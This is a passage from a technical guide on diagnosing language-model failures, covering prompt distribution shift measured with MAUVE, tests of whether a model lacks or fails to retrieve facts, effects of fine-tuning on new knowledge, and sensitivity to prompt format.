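4. Form a mixture R = λP + (1 − λ)Q for many values of λ between 0 and 1, and calculate how far P and Q each diverge from it. The divergence is KL(P‖R) = Σ P(i) · log(P(i)/R(i)), summed over the clusters, and likewise for Q.
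5. For each λ, plot the point with coordinates exp(−c·KL(Q‖R)) and exp(−c·KL(P‖R)), where c is a constant, commonly 5. The score is the area under the resulting curve.

Two divergences are necessary because the training set may contain many prompts that users rarely send, or few of the prompts that they often send. Using the mixture avoids the infinite divergence that results from comparing P directly with Q when a cluster contains training prompts but no new ones.

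The score is 1 when the two sets have identical cluster shares. If there are only two clusters, casual questions and detailed instructions, and the casual share falls from 80% to 20%, the score is about 0.36 with c = 5. With the same c, two sets with no cluster in common score about 0.004.

The score depends on the embedding model, the clusters and the sample size, so it means little on its own. An analyst should also calculate it between random samples from the same source, which won't score exactly 1, and compare other scores with that baseline.

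### What happened with real prompts

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, applied MAUVE to WildChat. This is a collection of about a million prompts that people sent to OpenAI models from April 2023 to May 2024, allowing researchers to use the data in return for free access. The study, which they call LENS, kept the first prompt and reply from 479,000 conversations that a classifier had marked as English. They split these in three ways:

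- **Time:** twelve equal slices, which they call months. A model trains on data up to one month and answers prompts from a later one.
- **User group:** eight groups, based on when an IP address first appeared and how many prompts it sent per day. A model trains on one group and answers another's prompts.
- **Place:** nine cities and regions, including California, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo. A model trains on one and answers prompts from another.

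This produced 192 pairings of training and test data, using 27 training sets. The researchers fine-tuned three base models (Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B) on each training set to imitate the OpenAI models' replies, which made 81 fine-tuned models. Each training set had 10,000 prompts, or 5,000 for places.

Each pairing compared a model with an "oracle", the same base model tuned on other prompts from the same bucket as the test prompts. Both models answered 100 test prompts per pairing, for 57,600 comparisons in total. GPT-4o picked the better reply or declared a tie.

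| Split | Pairings | Average MAUVE | Lost to the oracle | Beat the oracle | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |
| Random samples | 72 | 0.96 | not reported | not reported | not reported |

(The published rates add up to slightly less than 100%.)

The prompts clearly changed in all three ways. The average loss rate, which the abstract describes as "large performance drops", was 73%. This means that GPT-4o chose the oracle's reply in 73 of every 100 comparisons, not that accuracy fell by 73%. Two models could answer every question correctly and still produce this result if GPT-4o favored the way one of them laid out its answers. The rate does not show how much worse the losing replies were, or whether users would have found them acceptable.

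The time split shows the difference most clearly. The models trained on older data lost 44% of comparisons and won 37%. Leaving out ties, they lost about 54%, which is close to even. In the user-group split, the same calculation gives 98%.

This is odd because the user groups differed less than the time slices did, as measured by MAUVE. The choice of opponent probably explains part of it. In the time split, the oracle trained on all months up to and including the test month. For test prompts from month 5, only about a sixth of its data came from that month. Half came from months 0 to 2, which a model with a three-month lag would also have trained on, so the two models had learned from much the same data. In the user-group split, all of the oracle's data came from the test group.

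Near-copies may also have contributed. Seegmiller and Preum removed exact duplicates but found that heavy users often sent the same template with small changes. An oracle tuned on a user group could have trained on a template and then been tested on a variant of it, much like the paraphrased questions in *LMD3*. The model it was compared with would have been tuned on no prompts from that user. The study does not measure how much this mattered, nor does it report a loss rate for two models tuned on separate random samples, which would show how uneven the comparisons are without any shift.

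MAUVE was more informative within a split. As the gap between training month and test month grew, the score fell and the loss rate tended to rise. In the location split, California and Tokyo were unusually similar, with a MAUVE of 0.54 for the model trained on Tokyo and tested on California. That model lost 77% of its comparisons, against an average of 88%. The score may therefore help rank shifts of the same type, but it poorly predicts which of two different types will do more damage.

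The researchers also read 90 pairs of prompts, chosen to show typical changes. Later prompts tended to be longer and to include more formatting instructions, which suggests a change in the form of tasks. Prompts from different places varied in subject and in their English. The language filter had missed one French prompt from Paris, so other languages may partly explain the very low MAUVE scores for places. MAUVE combines all these differences into one number, so it can't show which one is causing problems.

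Perplexity barely distinguished the real shifts from random samples, and for user groups it was even slightly lower than the random baseline. Seegmiller and Preum suspect that the models were pretrained on so much text that few prompts had high perplexity. If so, their measure of distance from the tuning data also reflected the pretraining corpus.

### How far tuning moves a base model

If tuning changes little of what a model writes, the pretraining corpus remains an important reference for its answers. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) measured how much tuning changes, token by token. They had a tuned model answer a question, always choosing its most probable next token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked where the tuned model's token ranked among the base model's predictions. If it ranked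 first, both models would have written the same token. They called a position "shifted" if the token ranked below third.

Across 1,000 questions, the token Llama-2-7B-chat chose was also the base model's top choice at 77.7% of positions and was in its top three at 92.2%. Two other pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, both tuned by supervised fine-tuning, had similarly few shifted positions, where the tuned model's token fell outside the base model's top three. The shifted tokens mostly expressed style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot", while the content words that answered the question mostly matched the base model's choices.

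The team also tried to get the same effect without tuning. They gave base models a system prompt and three carefully styled examples. In their own evaluation, the prompted models matched or beat some tuned versions of the same models, including Mistral-7B-Instruct. A few examples in the prompt could therefore achieve much of the tuning data's effect on the form of an answer, at least with the models of 2023.

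But the method may make the two models look more alike than they are in use, because the base model always continues text that the tuned model has started. An answer that begins "Thank you for asking! The" gives the base model a strong hint that a helpful reply comes next. On its own, it might have repeated the question or added more questions. Lin and colleagues found that the differences were largest near the start of the reply, where the base model doesn't yet have such a hint.

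Later work measures the effects of reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning separately. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) studies reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answers. It compares the models' full probability distributions at each position and finds almost no difference at more than 80% of positions in many cases, and at more than 98% in some. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applies the older ranking method to models tuned on reasoning and mathematics, and also finds that reinforcement learning changed the base model's choices much less than supervised fine-tuning did. It attributes much of the extra change from supervised fine-tuning to what the model included and how it presented it, rather than how it reasoned.

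A model's ability can change substantially even when few of its tokens do. The models in *Sparse but Critical* performed significantly better after reinforcement learning, even where nearly all positions stayed the same. In a 500-token solution, a 2% difference is ten tokens, and one of them could be the step where the model chooses the right method. Some of the changes also reversed predictions the base model had been confident about. The pretraining corpus is a sensible first reference for the facts in an answer, but the later training data still matters for failures of form or reasoning, even when the average distance from the base model is small.

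### What measured distance misses

All of these measures compare texts or numerical summaries of texts. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) describes two ways they can miss a shift. The relevant difference may lie outside the text, for instance in who wrote or labelled it. Or it may be in the text, where a human reader could find it, but be lost when a model turns the text into a vector.

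The helpdesk's priority scale is an example of a difference outside the text. Two companies with opposite scales can receive identical tickets. MAUVE between the two sets of tickets would be 1, but a model that had learned one company's scale would get most of the other's priorities backwards.

To study information lost inside the model, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael used MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, and two altered versions of it. The simple version changes surface details such as the numbers. The hard version changes the logic of the problem, so the original solution method may no longer work. They expected that GPT-4.1, the model under evaluation, had seen the original problems in training but not the altered ones.

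They then estimated GPT-4.1's performance on the altered problems from the original problems and their answers, plus the text of the altered problems without answers. The method extends covariate-shift weighting with a model that predicts the error directly. They repeated the estimate with several text representations. The standard adjusted estimate overstated GPT-4.1's performance on both altered sets, and more so on the hard one.

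Suppose that two types of problem are equally common in the original set, but the new set has 80% of the first type and 20% of the second. Each type's weight is its share of the new set divided by its share of the original, so the weights are 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the average of their squares is (2.56 + 0.16)/2 = 1.36. If a representation cannot distinguish the two types, every weight is 1, and so is the average of their squares.

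For the hard problems, most of the simpler representations, including those from the older language models BERT, RoBERTa and MiniLM, gave an average close to 1, indicating that the two sets overlapped almost perfectly. GPT-4.1's own representation gave a much larger value. *LMD3* also uses embedding models from the MiniLM family, so its density estimates might fail to separate a hard variant from the familiar problem it came from.

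Without knowing what is missing, one can still ask how much harm it could do. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael derive a limit on the gap between the adjusted estimate and the true average loss:

gap ≤ ρ · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν

ν is the square root of the average squared weight, and σ measures how badly the available information predicts the loss. Both can be estimated from the data. C_Y measures how much the missing information would improve that prediction, and C_D measures how much it would help the weights distinguish the two datasets. ρ measures how strongly those two contributions are correlated. If the missing information is irrelevant to either the loss or the difference between the datasets, the limit is zero.

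ρ, C_Y and C_D depend on the missing information, so an analyst has to assume values for them. One way to choose these values is to hide some known features, measure how much the estimate changes, and assume that the missing features matter about as much. With some labelled examples from the new data, the analyst can instead calculate how large the product of the three must be for the limit to reach the observed loss.

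The same limit can be used to train a model to minimise its worst plausible loss. In one experiment, the model predicted how positive a sentence seemed to readers, and the training and test sentences differed in how positive their writers had meant them to be. In another, a hate-speech classifier was trained on Reddit comments and tested on comments from Gab, another social network. Allowing for missing information improved test performance in both cases. The best value of the product was about 0.8 for the sentences and 0.06 for hate speech, and more pessimistic settings made performance worse. The larger value for the sentences makes sense because the writers' intentions were not fully visible in them.

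## Testing whether the model lacks the knowledge

Comparing a question with the training corpus can suggest that the model was never trained on the fact needed to answer it, but few people outside the developer have the corpus, so the usual substitute is to question the model itself. A wrong answer may mean that the model never learned the fact, or that it learned the fact but failed to retrieve it for that particular question.

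### Three boundaries and four types of knowledge

A survey, *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), defines this difference formally. Let k be a piece of knowledge, such as who was mayor of the Burgundy village in 1911, and let Q_k be the set of all question-and-answer pairs that express it, in every possible wording. A tester can try only some of them, a subset written Q̂_k. The model passes on a pair (q, a) if P(a|q), the probability it gives the right answer, is above a threshold ε. This gives three boundaries, each inside the one before:

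- **Universal:** everything that humans know and can express as questions and answers.
- **Parametric:** everything stored in one model's parameters, so that at least one wording in Q_k gets the right answer.
- **Outward:** everything the model answers correctly under all the wordings in Q̂_k.

The boundaries separate four types of knowledge:

| Type | Condition | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-agnostic known | P(a\|q) > ε for every pair in Q̂_k | Every wording tried works |
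| Prompt-sensitive known | P(a\|q) > ε for some pair in Q_k, but below ε for some pair in Q̂_k | A wording tried fails, but some wording works |
| Model-specific unknown | P(a\|q) < ε for every pair in Q_k | No wording works |
| Model-agnostic unknown | Q_k is empty | Humans have no answer to grade against |

If a model fails on all five wordings a tester tries, it may never have learned the fact, or a sixth wording may work, which would make the fact prompt-sensitive. No finite number of failures can rule out the second possibility. The main objection to finding a boundary by questioning is therefore that the boundary depends on the questions. The outward boundary can also include too many facts, since a fact that passes five wordings might fail a sixth.

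Knowledge-boundary shift covers both cases, but the repairs differ, because a stored fact may need only a better prompt or more computation.

### Stored facts that the model doesn't retrieve

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) measured how often each case occurs by testing 13 models in two ways on each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

They tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the article's text up to the answer. The model passed if it could either complete the sentence or answer a question about it. They tested whether it could retrieve the fact by asking four questions without the article, all of which it had to pass. Two were direct, such as where Oasis played its first gig, and two were reversed, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They sampled eight answers to each question, and the model passed if more than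 half of the gradable answers were correct.

By this measure, the 2025 frontier models GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Such models failed to retrieve about a quarter to a third of the facts when they answered directly, and 11% to 12% when they first wrote intermediate text (thinking). In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts the model hadn't stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while retrieval failures made up a growing share of the remaining errors.

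Reversing the question made retrieval harder. GPT-5 retrieved 82.9% of the facts it had stored when the questions were direct and 74% when they were reversed. But in multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, so the models could often recognise an answer that they couldn't produce. Changing only the phrasing had no significant effect in any of 104 tests, so a tester who wants varied questions should do more than swap synonyms. Those tests compared overall performance, though, and retrieving an individual fact may still depend on how the question is worded.

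The scoring rules probably exaggerate the gap between storage and retrieval. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each question would pass at least one of two questions 99% of the time, but all of four questions only 66% of the time. Real results aren't independent, so the exaggeration is smaller, but it is unlikely to be zero. The benefit of thinking is easier to interpret because the same rule applies with and without it. In models designed for it, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but not retrieved directly, and at most about 20% of the facts they hadn't stored.

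Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, reached a similar conclusion by asking three models each question up to 100 times, with thinking on and with it off, and counting the questions answered correctly at least once. Thinking always raised this count, and nearly doubled it for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of 1,000 short factual questions. About 90% of the questions in that set take a single step to answer, so the models weren't benefiting much from breaking problems down.

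Some of the gain from thinking came from extra computation alone. When the researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's thinking text with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its single-attempt accuracy was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without thinking. Much of the rest came from related facts that the model wrote down before answering. But when it made up some of those facts, the final answer was more likely to be wrong.

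By default, reasoning models don't necessarily recall stored facts as well as they could. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found this by testing four models on two sets of factual questions, with and without an instruction to think step by step.

The measured boundary of a model's knowledge depends on the wordings, the number of samples and the thinking mode, so a tester should report all three. More samples are not always better, because a model can produce the right answer by guessing. If the answer is one of the twelve months, 100 random guesses will include the right one more than 99.9% of the time.

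### Rare facts

The first reason a model may lack a fact is that the fact is rare in its pretraining data. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many pretraining documents were relevant to each of thousands of trivia questions. A document was relevant to "In what city was the poet Dante born?" if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. Accuracy for BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% on questions with about 10 relevant documents to above 55% on questions with about 10,000.

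Questions about rare facts might be harder, so the team checked human accuracy on a second set of questions. People who could see the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. The team also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on the sampled questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on those with few, so removing the documents made little difference there. This is good evidence that the model's knowledge comes from these documents, at least for common facts.

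*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) used Wikipedia page views in place of document counts, which is practical when the corpus is secret. On the 4,000 least popular questions in its set of 14,000, a model with 6 billion parameters got 15% right and the much larger GPT-3 davinci-003 got 19%. Kandpal and colleagues estimated that good accuracy on rare questions would take about a quadrillion parameters if only size changed.

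More recent results suggest that outlook is too pessimistic, at least for facts with a Wikipedia article. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of their pages. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Without thinking, it retrieved 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored and 84.6% of the popular ones. Thinking raised retrieval by about 20 percentage points for the rare facts and 11 for the popular ones.

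So rarity still predicts failure, but in the strongest models it has become weaker evidence that the model never learned the fact. These results may not apply to a company's internal product codes, because even the least-viewed Wikipedia articles are public and probably in the training data.

A correct answer about a rare entity can also be a guess. *When Not to Trust Language Models* found that models did well on questions asking for a country even when the subject was obscure, probably because they could use surface clues. Questions about directors or authors are harder to guess, so they are better for testing whether a model has the knowledge.

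### Recent facts and the effective cutoff

The second source is time. Developers usually state a knowledge cutoff, but a model's knowledge may not extend evenly up to that date. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) define an effective cutoff for each source within the training data. They estimate it without access to the training data, by testing the model on different versions of that source. They found that effective cutoffs often differ drastically from the stated ones.

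A model's knowledge can be older than its training cutoff suggests. A web crawl made in 2024 also collects pages that nobody has edited since 2019. A footballer's old club may appear in ten years of match reports and his new club in two months of them. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* cites a finding that Llama 2, with training data running to 2022, tended to use information from 2019. A single cutoff date is therefore too coarse for diagnosis, because a model might be up to date on programming libraries and two years behind on local government.

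*LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates models' training cutoffs from their answers to questions about dated events. xAI's Grok-4 answered well about events from early 2021 through late 2024. After that its answers got worse and its refusals rose sharply, and the benchmark puts its earliest probable cutoff at late 2024. Here answer quality and refusals indicate the same cutoff, but they can differ. A developer can train a model to decline questions about anything after a stated date, and the model would then refuse even if its training data included some later facts. Counting those refusals as errors would make the cutoff look earlier than it is.

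An outdated answer, such as Messi's former club, deserves a different label from a made-up club, which would suggest that the model has no fact at all about his club. Consistently outdated answers on one subject point to an early effective cutoff for the source of that information.

### Facts that tuning adds

Tuning data can contain facts that the base model never learned. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a model trains on such facts. They first had to determine which facts were new to PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, and their method is a useful example of how to test for missing knowledge in general.

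They put each question into ten prompts, each with four randomly chosen worked examples. For each prompt they took one greedy answer, in which the model always picks its most probable next token, and 16 answers with some randomness. That makes 170 answers per question, which they sorted as follows:

| Category | Rule | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Every greedy answer is correct | 24% |
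| Maybe known | Some greedy answers are correct | 23% |
| Weakly known | No greedy answer is correct, but some random ones are | 17% |
| Unknown | None of the 170 answers is correct | 36% |

The "unknown" label mostly held up. Across the models they later tuned on single categories, accuracy on unknown test questions never exceeded 3.2%.

They then tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. It learned the unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, after 5 to 10 epochs, the unknown examples did almost no harm. With half the examples unknown, continuing to 50 epochs lowered test accuracy from 43.0% to 38.8%. A regression summarised the pattern:

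accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 · (known examples learned) − 8.3 · (unknown examples learned)

Both quantities are shares of the whole tuning set. Learning every unknown example in a set that is half unknown therefore lowers accuracy by about 4 points. A model tuned only on unknown facts for 50 epochs answered 55.8% of the highly known test questions correctly, down from 95.6% when training stopped early.

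The study used a single model, but *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in two Qwen 2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy on known facts left out of the tuning data peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. Accuracy stayed stable when the tuning data had only known facts. Ordinary instruction data had a smaller effect. After tuning on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a common instruction dataset, accuracy on such facts was 7.4 points below its peak and 2.6 points below where it started.

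#### Why new facts do damage

One explanation is that the model learns a habit of answering without knowledge. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found evidence of such a habit in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They propose that when a model can't work out the answers to unfamiliar tuning examples, it can still reduce its loss by learning what those answers usually look like. It then makes the same blind guess when users ask unfamiliar questions.

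Researchers tested Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions after tuning it on different sets of answers. In one tuning set, the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, but the answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C. As test questions became less familiar, the tuned model's predictions moved towards an even split between B and C. When the answers to unfamiliar tuning questions were spread evenly over all four options, the predictions moved towards an even split among all four.

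Kaplan and colleagues dispute that models lose existing knowledge because they learn to answer without knowing. They tuned models on invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers. If learning to answer without knowing were the whole explanation, both kinds of name should do similar damage. With a million invented places, the realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points and the identifiers by at most 4. In a comparison with 10,000 places of each kind, partly random names did more damage than the identifiers and less than the realistic names.

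Their explanation is that the model represents similar names in similar ways, so learning where Bergadena is disturbs what it has stored about Milan. Penalising changes in the model's output probabilities during tuning cut the drop from 15 points to about 2.

This is fairly strong evidence against a general habit that applies to every question. However, a habit tied to realistic-looking names might produce a similar pattern. The invented places also all involved one relation, from location to country, and Gekhman and colleagues had found that unknown facts of one kind also hurt accuracy on other kinds of question. Kang and colleagues were explaining what a model says when it has no answer, so their result can hold even if interference causes the forgetting.

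To diagnose missing knowledge, a tester should question the tuned model that people use. The base model is also worth testing if it is available, with a few worked examples in the prompt so that it answers in the right form. If only the base model retrieves a fact, the fact was in the pretraining data, and tuning has either erased it or made it harder to retrieve.

### Abstentions

*Head-to-Tail* (2023), a benchmark of facts about popular and obscure entities, reports correct, wrong and missing answers separately, because "I don't know" is neither correct nor equivalent to a wrong answer. An experiment by Gekhman and colleagues shows how misleading a single accuracy figure can be.

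They took the half-and-half tuning set and replaced the answers to all the unknown questions with "I don't know". With early stopping, accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer rose from 43.0% to 61.8%. But the new model answered only 58.7% of the questions. Multiplying the two gives the share of all questions:

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
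| Unknown answers replaced | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |

The second model gave fewer correct answers and far fewer wrong ones. Many users would prefer it, but its higher accuracy doesn't mean it retrieves more facts.

How often a model abstains also depends on its rewards. Kang and colleagues trained models by reinforcement learning with +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. On a four-option question, a random guess scores 0.25 · 2 − 0.75 · 3 = −1.75 on average. When abstaining also scored −3, guessing was better, and the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. It abstained on them when abstaining scored 0. Under that second scheme, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the chance p of being right is above 60%, where 2p − 3(1 − p) becomes positive.

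A model may abstain on a question it would have answered correctly half the time, so an abstention doesn't show that it lacks the knowledge. If a model abstains often, the tester can ask again, telling it to give its best guess, and record those answers separately.

### The sampling test

These findings suggest a procedure for testing a failing model:

1. Turn off search and record whether thinking is on.
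2. Choose facts like those in the failing requests, with short answers that are hard to guess. Leave out questions with disputed or ambiguous answers.
3. Sort the facts by how often the entity appears in public text and by date. Page views will do if the corpus is secret.
4. Write several wordings of each question. Include a reversed question and one with some context from the original source.
5. Add invented entities with realistic names, after checking that the names really are unused.
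6. Sample several answers to each wording, in separate conversations so that one answer can't influence the next.
7. Count correct, wrong, outdated and abstained answers separately.

Asking about invented entities shows how the model answers when it cannot have learned the fact. If it describes 60% of invented products as printers, then the answer "printer" for a real product is weak evidence that it has learned what that product is. The invented names should resemble real ones, because a string of random characters is easy to distinguish from a real name.

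The number of samples matters most for facts that the model rarely retrieves. If each sample has a 5% chance of containing the correct answer, a set of 20 samples will miss it 36% of the time, and a set of 170 will miss it about once in 6,000 attempts.

Suppose the helpdesk's model keeps giving wrong technical details about products. The numbers that follow are invented. The tester picks 50 facts in each of three groups, plus 50 questions about invented products, and collects 20 answers to each (four wordings, five samples each):

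| Products | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Facts with any correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known, before the cutoff | 880 | 90 | 30 | 50 of 50 |
| Obscure, before the cutoff | 340 | 460 | 200 | 31 of 50 |
| Released after the cutoff | 20 | 680 | 300 | 4 of 50 |
| Invented | none possible | 640 | 360 | none possible |

The questions about well-known products have the same form and take the same number of steps as the other questions. The model answered 88% of them correctly, so the form and difficulty of the questions are unlikely to explain its failures on the others.

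The model treats new products much like invented ones. It got four of the new facts right at least once, presumably by guessing from the names, which gives a rough estimate of how many it can get right that way.

For obscure products the figure is 31 of 50, well above the guessing level, so the model has probably stored a little over half of those facts. Suppose the tester turns thinking on, and correct answers about obscure products rise from 340 to 520 while those about new products barely change. This would also support the view that many of the obscure facts are stored but hard to retrieve, while the new ones are missing. The tester can't tell whether the 19 obscure facts that never got a correct answer are missing or hard to retrieve. A sensible label for them is "not retrieved in 20 attempts", with the settings noted beside it.

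The estimate for obscure products is also based on only 50 facts, because the twenty answers about each fact aren't independent. With a sample of that size, the true share of facts with at least one correct answer could plausibly be anywhere from about half to three-quarters.

Two recent methods try to automate parts of this. In *Deep Learning-based Method for Expressing Knowledge Boundary of Black-Box LLM*, Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) add a category for partial knowledge between "know" and "unknow", because a correct answer with low probability fits neither. During training, their score is the probability p of the model's answer if the answer is correct and 1 − p if it is wrong. An answer with p = 0.55 scores 0.55 or 0.45, so it falls in the middle category whether it is right or wrong. Confident errors get a low score, so the "unknow" category doesn't separate missing facts from facts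 the model has learned wrongly, a distinction that matters when choosing a repair.

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, have a second model generate the questions. The method searches for places where the uncertainty of the target model's responses changes sharply, and treats low uncertainty as a sign of knowledge. This search can find gaps that a fixed test set misses. But its reward depends on uncertainty rather than correctness, so a confident mistake can count as knowledge. The boundary also still depends on the questions, and therefore on the model that writes them. Wang and Lu tested the method on small, older models, so its value for current ones is unclear.

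### When the model can search

A fact's absence from the parameters matters less when the model can search, because it may be able to look the fact up. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, a 2.7-billion-parameter model given one retrieved Wikipedia paragraph per question beat GPT-3 davinci-003 without retrieval on the 4,000 questions about the least popular entities. For large models, though, retrieval sometimes made answers about popular entities worse, because the retrieved paragraph was misleading. The best results came from retrieving only when the entity was obscure enough.

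A wrong answer from a system with search therefore has more possible causes. The model may have skipped the search because it already had an outdated answer. It may have searched and found nothing, or found a page about a different product with a similar name. Or it may have found the right page but still relied on its memory, as earlier studies cited in the same paper had observed.

The record of searches separates most of these cases. If the model didn't search, the tester should look at when it decides to search. If it searched but the results didn't contain the answer, the gap is in the index or the query, and the tester should measure shift against the searchable collection as well as the pretraining corpus. Rarity can still matter in this case, since Kandpal and colleagues found that systems with retrieval also did somewhat worse on facts with few relevant documents. If the results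 contained the answer, the model had the fact when it replied, so the failure was not a knowledge gap.

The sampling test is worth running both with and without search. Without search, it measures what the model can retrieve from its own parameters. Adding search makes invented products a stricter control, because a search for them should find nothing. If the model still describes their features, the problem isn't missing knowledge, and a larger search index won't fix it.

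## Testing whether the form of the task is unfamiliar

A model that answers a question correctly in one form and wrongly in another probably has the knowledge it needs. The test for task-format shift therefore keeps the content of a request the same and changes its form. "Form" covers several features, and a model can be sensitive to one but not the others. For the helpdesk model that marks tickets as urgent or not urgent, they are:

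- **Wording:** whether the instruction asks for the ticket's "priority" or "how soon we should deal with this".
- **Typos and spacing:** what the customer's typing does to the text.
- **Separators and templates:** the characters between worked examples and the layout around the ticket.
- **Answer type:** whether the model chooses from a list, judges a statement true or false, fills in a blank or answers freely.
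- **Output schema:** the exact structure of the reply, such as JSON, a notation for labelled data that other programs can read.
- **Turns:** whether the customer explains the problem in one message or in five.

Sensitivity to form is only indirect evidence that the form is rare in the training data. Typos, for instance, are common on the web but can make a model less accurate.

Instruction tuning made many more forms familiar. In 2021, two projects, FLAN at Google and T0 in the BigScience collaboration, rewrote examples from existing datasets as instructions, using several templates per dataset, and each trained a model on the mixture. The tuned models could then follow instructions for kinds of task left out of the training. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis (Sadrieh, 2026), reviews later work, in which language models often write the alternative wordings. It also cites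 evidence that instruction-tuned models still do worse when a valid instruction is phrased in a way they haven't seen.

### Typos, padding and paraphrases

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) applied 15 kinds of change to standard test questions. Six altered words or spacing: typos, missing stopwords (such as "of" and "to"), merged words, split words, spaces around punctuation and random runs of spaces. Three padded the question with five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end. Three added context, such as a persona or an emotional phrase, and the other three were paraphrases by GPT-4o.

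None of these changes should affect the right answer. To check, the team had GPT-5 judge 2,400 questions altered by the four riskiest changes. It found five that had lost information needed for the answer, for example because a change had broken up "greater than".

The main results come from six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, GPQA and LogiQA. For prompts without worked examples, the table gives each model's average accuracy on the original questions and how many percentage points it lost under the most harmful change in each group.

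| Model | Original accuracy | Words and spacing | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
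| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Changes to words and spacing hurt every model by a similar amount. The typo test was severe, though, with a 50% chance of altering each word. Picking the worst change in each group also overstates the effect of a typical one. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points from random runs of spaces, 4.3 from typos and 0.2 from spaces around punctuation.

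The GPT-5 results are weak evidence about the model with its full reasoning. The team ran it with minimal reasoning to save computation, and even on the original questions it scored below Qwen3-4B, a very small model. It also lost between 3.5 and 9.3 points under all twelve changes other than padding, including harmless ones such as spaces around punctuation. A loss that uniform may have a cause other than the changes themselves, such as a difference in how the baseline ran. Both commercial models date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

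A single change also altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, counting even swaps between two models with nearly equal scores. Rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 when they are identical and 0.94 when one pair of neighbours in a list of six swaps places. Without worked examples, the average correlation was 0.63 for padding with line breaks, 0.67 for quotation marks, and between 0.80 and 0.91 for the other changes. The first two could therefore reorder a leaderboard substantially, while the others mostly moved models by a place or two.

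### Separating hard items from sensitive ones

A drop in average accuracy may not show how many individual answers changed. Romanou and colleagues therefore divide the variance of a model's scores into a part due to item difficulty and a part due to the prompt.

Let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let p_d be the share of wordings under which the model answers item d correctly, and let p̄ be its average score over all items and wordings. Then for any answer

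Y − p̄ = (Y − p_d) + (p_d − p̄)

Now square both sides and average over all the answers. The cross term vanishes, because the differences Y − p_d add up to zero within each item. And since Y is either 0 or 1, the average of (Y − p_d)² within an item is p_d(1 − p_d). This leaves

Var(Y) = average of (p_d − p̄)² + average of p_d(1 − p_d)

The average of (p_d − p̄)² measures item difficulty. It is large when the model consistently gets some items right and others wrong. The average of p_d(1 − p_d) measures prompt sensitivity, and it is zero if no answer changes between correct and wrong.

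Here is the calculation for four invented items and three wordings:

| Item | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | p_d | (p_d − p̄)² | p_d(1 − p_d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 0 |
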